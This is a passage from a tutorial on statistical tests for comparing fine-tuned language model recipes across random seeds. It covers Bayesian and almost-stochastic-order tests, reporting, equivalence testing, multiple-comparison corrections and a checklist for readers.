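4. Average every difference with every other and with itself, and find the weighted share of averages that fall below, inside and above the region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many thousands of times, and count how often each share is the largest.

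The Bayesian test doesn't assume symmetry, but it assumes that the differences are independent draws from one distribution. Its main advantage is that researchers can use it to conclude that two methods are practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues compared a decision-tree program with a slightly modified version over 54 data sets. The ordinary signed-rank p-value was 0.000 to three decimals, but the Bayesian test gave a probability of 1.000 that the two were practically equivalent. A researcher who cares about gains of half a point would need a region of practical equivalence narrower than 1 point.

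With few seeds, the probabilities can be far too extreme. If the region has zero width, the method gives a 99.1% probability that the variant is better when it wins all of three pairs, and 99.9% when it wins all of five. Two identical recipes would produce differences that all point in the same direction one time in four with three pairs, and one time in 16 with five. The prior is so weak that the method treats a handful of differences as almost the whole population, so using it does not remove the need for a minimum number of seeds.

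### Almost stochastic order

Almost stochastic order compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages. A variant is stochastically larger than a baseline if it scores at least as well at every quantile, so its worst runs are no worse than the baseline's worst runs, its median run is no worse than the baseline's median run, and so on. Methods seldom meet this standard in practice, so the test measures how far they are from meeting it.

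When both recipes have the same number of runs, the researcher sorts each recipe's scores and compares them rank by rank. She squares the gaps, then divides the sum for the ranks where the variant is behind by the sum for all ranks. This violation ratio is 0 if the variant is never behind and 1 if it is never ahead. In the ten-pair example, the variant is 85 items ahead at the two lowest ranks and 2 to 6 behind at the other eight, so the ratio is 147/14,597, or about 0.01. The ratio is this small because the two failures account for 99% of the total once the gaps are squared.

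The test then uses bootstrap resampling to calculate an upper bound on the ratio. Ulmer and colleagues recommend calling the variant better if the bound is below 0.2. In the ten-pair example, about one resample in nine contains no failed baseline run, and the ratio then jumps to nearly 1. This raises the bound to about 0.5, so the test is inconclusive.

Almost stochastic order doesn't require normal or symmetric scores, only a bounded range and a finite variance. But it ignores the pairing, and its upper bound is exact only for very large samples. In simulations by Ulmer and colleagues, the two methods' scores were normally distributed and their means differed by a third of a standard deviation. With 20 runs of each method, almost stochastic order detected the difference 15% of the time, the signed-rank test 25% and the t-test 27%. Its false alarm rate was 2.8%, compared with 4% to 5% for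 the other two. Ulmer and colleagues think fewer false alarms are worth the lost power. But losing power is a serious drawback when testing gains of a fraction of a point on MRPC, where power is already very low.

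## Reporting the result and checking someone else's

None of the tests showed a significant gain in the researcher's eight pairs of MRPC runs. The result is still worth reporting, as long as readers can see how large a gain or loss is consistent with the data.

### What to report

Readers can rerun a paired test only if they have every score and know which baseline run goes with which variant run. Suppose these are the counts behind the eight differences:

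| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, correct of 408 | 367 | 365 | 368 | 364 | 369 | 367 | 368 | 369 |
| Variant, correct of 408 | 372 | 367 | 367 | 367 | 369 | 371 | 370 | 366 |
| Difference | +5 | +2 | −1 | +3 | 0 | +4 | +2 | −3 |

If a paper listed the same 16 scores from lowest to highest, without the seeds, a reader might pair the lowest baseline score with the lowest variant score, and so on. The variant would score higher in six pairs and tie in two, and the p-value would drop from 0.172 to 0.031. The means and standard deviations would be the same.

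Most papers give only those summaries, and some give less. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers in that field reporting standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

The number after a "±" is ambiguous unless the report says what it measures. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors, in a checklist that *BayesJudge* (2026) reprints, to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it covers. For the eight pairs, "0.37 ± 0.65" and "0.37 ± 0.23" are both correct, because the first gives the standard deviation of the differences and the second gives the standard error of their mean.

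Besides the scores, a report needs:

- the estimated gain, with a confidence interval
- the name of the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how it treats zeros
- the number of pairs, and how many of them differ
- the smallest attainable p-value
- the population that the claim covers, such as new seeds, new test items or both

For the running example, the paragraph could read:

> Over eight pairs of runs with shared seeds (1 to 8), mean accuracy on MRPC's 408 validation items was 89.98% for the baseline and 90.35% for the variant. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the gain is 0.43 points, with a 96% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.98 points. A two-sided exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using Pratt's rule for the one zero difference, gives p = 0.19. The smallest attainable p-value with seven nonzero differences is 0.016. We chose the seeds, the metric and the test before the first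 run and made no other comparisons. The interval applies to new seeds on these 408 items, but not to new sentence pairs. The result is inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost one point.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A p-value of 0.19 could come from a useless change or from a useful one that eight pairs are too few to detect. Authors often report such results as "no difference" anyway. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

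Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, compares a new fine-tuning method with LoRA on programming problems. With three seeds each on one model, the new method scored 71.8% and LoRA 71.4%, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.4 points. Young accurately calls the two "statistically indistinguishable at this sample size" but elsewhere describes them as "tied". A 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to 4.1 points, so either method could be better by three points.

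*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) words the same limitation better, noting that three seeds can establish the absence of a large effect but not the absence of an effect.

### "No significant loss" on 366 sentence pairs

Kumar and Joshi's study of consistency between swapped sentences depends on a claim of this kind. They fine-tuned each model with four seeds and tried two versions of the added objective, one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the other the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence to measure how far apart a model's two answers are. The 1.7-point drop mentioned earlier came from the JS version. BERT-base lost 5.3 points with the KL version. The paper describes the new models as not losing accuracy "significantly".

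The paper names McNemar's test, at a significance level of 0.01, only for the gains in consistency. For accuracy, it says only "statistically evaluated" and does not name the test.

If the test was a signed-rank test across the four seeds, it could not have found any loss significant, however large, because the smallest attainable p-value is 0.125. If it was McNemar's test, the result depends on how many items the models disagreed on, which the paper doesn't report. The estimate in the table comes from the equation that Card and colleagues fitted to GLUE predictions, with the average accuracies treated as those of one pair of models.

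| Model and version | Accuracy on MRPC | Loss in items | Estimated p-value, McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, JS | 78.3% to 76.6% | 6 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base, KL | 78.3% to 73.0% | 19 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-base, JS | 82.4% to 79.2% | 12 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, KL | 82.4% to 74.7% | 28 | 0.001 |

These p-values are rough because the equation comes from much stronger models. But the RoBERTa loss with KL would be significant at 0.05 however often the two models disagreed. With those accuracies, they can disagree on at most 157 of the 366 items, and even then a gap of 28 items gives a p-value of about 0.02.

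The QQP result is clearer. Kumar and Joshi report that BERT-base fell from 89.5% to 87.1% with KL on 36,384 test items, a loss of about 870 correct answers. Even if the two models never got the same item wrong, which would maximize their disagreement, the gap would be more than nine standard errors from zero. An ordinary McNemar's test on QQP therefore wouldn't support the claim of no significant loss.

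The JS version may be harmless. On QQP it scored 0.2 points above the baseline with BERT-base and 0.2 below with RoBERTa-base. But the MRPC result for BERT-base adds little support for this, because a 95% interval for the 1.7-point drop would run from a loss of nearly 6 points to a gain of about 2.

### Testing for equivalence

To show that two recipes perform about equally well, the researcher needs an equivalence test. She first chooses a margin, the largest difference she would consider negligible. The usual procedure is then to run two one-sided tests, one of the null hypothesis that the variant is worse by at least the margin and one of the null hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. If both p-values are below 0.05, she can conclude that the true difference lies inside the margin.

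The signed-rank test can be used for both one-sided tests of equivalence. On MRPC's 408-item validation set, a margin of 1 point is 4.08 items. Adding 4.08 to each of the eight differences makes them all positive, so the one-sided p-value against a loss of that size is 1/256 = 0.004. Subtracting 4.08 leaves only one positive difference, with rank 2, so the p-value against a gain of that size is 3/256 = 0.012. The eight runs support equivalence within 1 point on these items. With a margin of half a point, the p-value against a gain is 0.26, so the result is inconclusive.

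*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level show equivalence exactly when the matching 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The 90% t-interval for the eight pairs runs from −0.07 to 0.81 points, which fits inside ±1 point but not inside ±0.5.

A result can be both significant and equivalent. With enough seeds on QQP, a gain of 0.03 points would differ significantly from zero and lie inside an equivalence margin of 0.1 points.

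Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the scores, based on the purpose of the comparison. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. For a method that halves memory use, that might be the largest accuracy loss a user would accept for the saving. Where no such limit exists, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This works poorly for small experiments on MRPC. Eight pairs with typical seed noise would give a margin of about 1.7 points, so a method could lose more accuracy than most papers claim to gain and still count as equivalent.

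For paired scores, Lakens's sample-size formula for 80% power becomes

n ≈ 8.6 (σ_d / margin)²,

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With the RoBERTa-large figures from earlier, a margin of half a point on MRPC requires about 61 pairs, and a margin of 0.1 points on QQP about seven. This assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If the variant is really 0.25 points better, showing that the difference is below 0.5 takes about 175 pairs on MRPC.

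More seeds may not be enough to support a claim about new sentence pairs. If changing the recipe adds disagreement on 1% of items, item noise alone makes the 90% interval extend 0.8 points either way on 408 items. No number of seeds could then bring the interval within a margin of half a point.

Kumar and Joshi needed only the half of the procedure that rules out losses larger than the margin, because a gain in accuracy would not have weakened their claim. This one-sided test is called a non-inferiority test. It would need about 9,300 test items, 25 times as many as they had, for 80% power to rule out a loss of more than 1 point between two equally accurate models that disagree on 15% of items. A signed-rank version across seeds would need at least five pairs.

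### How repeated attempts produce false positives

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test. If a researcher makes five independent comparisons and none of the changes does anything, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226,

or 23%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, list 12 such routes to a significant result, known together as p-hacking, and simulate their effect on false positives.

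In fine-tuning, three variants on two benchmarks with two metrics already make 12 comparisons, and scoring each run at several checkpoints multiplies that number. The comparisons are not independent, because the variants share a baseline and accuracy and F1 come from the same answers. The true risk is therefore usually below the figure in the table, but well above 5%.

| Comparisons | Chance of at least one false alarm if independent | Threshold for the lowest p-value | Fewest pairs that can reach it |
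|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 6 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.025 | 7 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 8 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.0042 | 9 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 10 |

Related metrics can give different impressions of the same result. With the JS objective, BERT-base's accuracy on MRPC fell by 1.7 points, but its F1 fell by only 0.1. An author who chose the metric after seeing these results could report either a noticeable loss or almost none.

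#### Holm's correction on MRPC and QQP

The thresholds in the table are those of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) recommends it as safe and easy to apply. Holm's correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results. It works through the p-values from lowest to highest:

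1. Compare the lowest of m p-values with 0.05/m.
2. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05.
3. At the first failure, stop and treat all the remaining results as non-significant.

With MRPC and QQP, the lower p-value must be at most 0.025 and the higher one at most 0.05. In the earlier example where the variant lost on QQP with all eight seeds, the p-values were 0.008 for QQP and 0.172 for MRPC. The loss on QQP meets its threshold, and the MRPC result remains inconclusive.

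Six pairs on each benchmark are not enough. Even if the variant won all 12, both p-values would be 0.031, and neither would be significant after correction. Winning all of seven pairs gives a p-value of 0.0156, so the researcher needs at least seven pairs on one of the two benchmarks. If that result is significant, six pairs could be enough on the other, but planning for seven on both is simpler.

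Holm's correction works no matter how closely the tests are related. A researcher who will claim an improvement only if the results on both benchmarks are significant doesn't need it, because requiring two successes already makes a false claim less likely. She can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing one metric, one checkpoint rule and one main comparison in advance. Young similarly names a single "anchor claim", tests it with ten seeds, and treats the three-seed comparisons as supporting evidence.

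#### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Testing again after each new batch of seeds is another way of making repeated attempts. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial while patients are still joining. For tests at the 5% level after equal batches, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the overall risk of a false alarm at 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. With unlimited testing, a false alarm is certain eventually.

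A researcher who wants the option of stopping early can use a stricter threshold at every look. Pocock's method, which came from clinical trials, sets it at 0.029 for two looks. The test can't give a p-value that low with only six pairs, so the first look should come at seven pairs or later.

Running new seeds can also help check a promising result. *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (2021) tested a method of averaging a model's weights during training. The results looked promising on four of the original five seeds, while the fifth did far worse. The promising results did not hold up with five more seeds.

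#### Keeping the best seed

Reporting only the best run inflates a score by a predictable amount. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For RoBERTa-large on MRPC, that is about 1.1 points. If only the best of five runs were reported, a variant with no real effect would therefore appear to beat a single baseline run by an average of about three times the 0.37-point difference in the opening case.

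### Bethard's survey of how papers use seeds

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classified 85 language processing papers from 2015 to 2021 by how they used random seeds.

| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 | safe |
| Combining several models into one | 13 | safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | safe |
| One fixed seed throughout | 24 | risky |
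| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 | risky |

More than half of the papers, 48 of 85, fell into the two risky groups. Bethard thinks the true share of papers using a single fixed seed is higher, because the search found only papers that contained the phrase "random seed", and papers that never mention seeds probably used just one. The sample was small and came from the first 100 search results.

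This comparison of recipes relies on the design in the last row of the table. Bethard objects to that design because a seed is only one of many settings. If the goal is to compare the best model each method can produce, most seeds give models that are worse than the best, so Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other setting and then comparing the two best models on resampled test items. If the goal is to compare the methods in general, runs that share one learning rate and one batch size are a narrow and biased sample, so the runs should vary in all their settings.

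The test is still valid, but the objection limits what it can show. Eight paired seeds support a claim about two exact recipes, which is what someone choosing between two configurations needs. They don't support the claim that one method beats another at other learning rates. He and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered more than other settings, which suggests that this gap is serious. To test the broader claim, a researcher can draw a new learning rate along with the seed for each pair, and use it for both runs. The signed-rank test remains valid, but the differences will probably be noisier, so she will need more pairs.

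Bethard's remedy for comparing the best models is to resample the test items. This accounts for noise from the choice of items, but a new search over seeds could select a different pair of models.

### Checks for a reader

A reader can make most of these checks from a paper's results tables and their captions.

1. The table gives one score per method, with no spread and no number of runs. Assume a single seed. Even a significant McNemar's test would then apply only to those two trained models.

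2. The gain on MRPC is a fraction of a point. Multiply it by 4.08 to get the number of validation items. A gain of one or two items needs far more runs than most papers have.

3. The baseline's scores match an earlier paper's to the last digit. The authors probably copied them, so the runs are not paired, and the two methods may have had unequal tuning.

4. A "±" has no explanation. If it is a standard error from n runs, multiply it by √n to get the standard deviation before comparing it with other papers.

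5. One method's standard deviation is several times the others'. Look for a failed run, and ask for the median or the individual scores.

6. A two-sided Wilcoxon p-value is below 0.05 with five or fewer seeds. An exact test can't produce this. A value of 0.043 with five seeds points to the normal approximation, and 0.031 to a one-sided test.

7. The same p-value, such as 0.0625 or 0.0020, appears in row after row. The test has reached its minimum, so compare the estimated gains instead.

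8. The Wilcoxon p-value is lower than 2/2ⁿ for the stated n seeds. The authors must have used something else as pairs, perhaps test items, folds or resamples, and the claim changes accordingly.

9. Only a few cells in a large table carry a significance mark. Count all the comparisons, including both metrics, and apply Holm's correction if the paper gives the p-values.

10. The number of seeds differs between rows, or the caption mentions the "best" run. Look for a rule that the authors set in advance. Without one, they may have added, dropped or selected runs after seeing the scores.

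11. The text calls two methods "comparable" while the table shows a gap of a point or more. Look for a margin and a confidence interval. If the paper has neither, the evidence doesn't show that the methods are equal.
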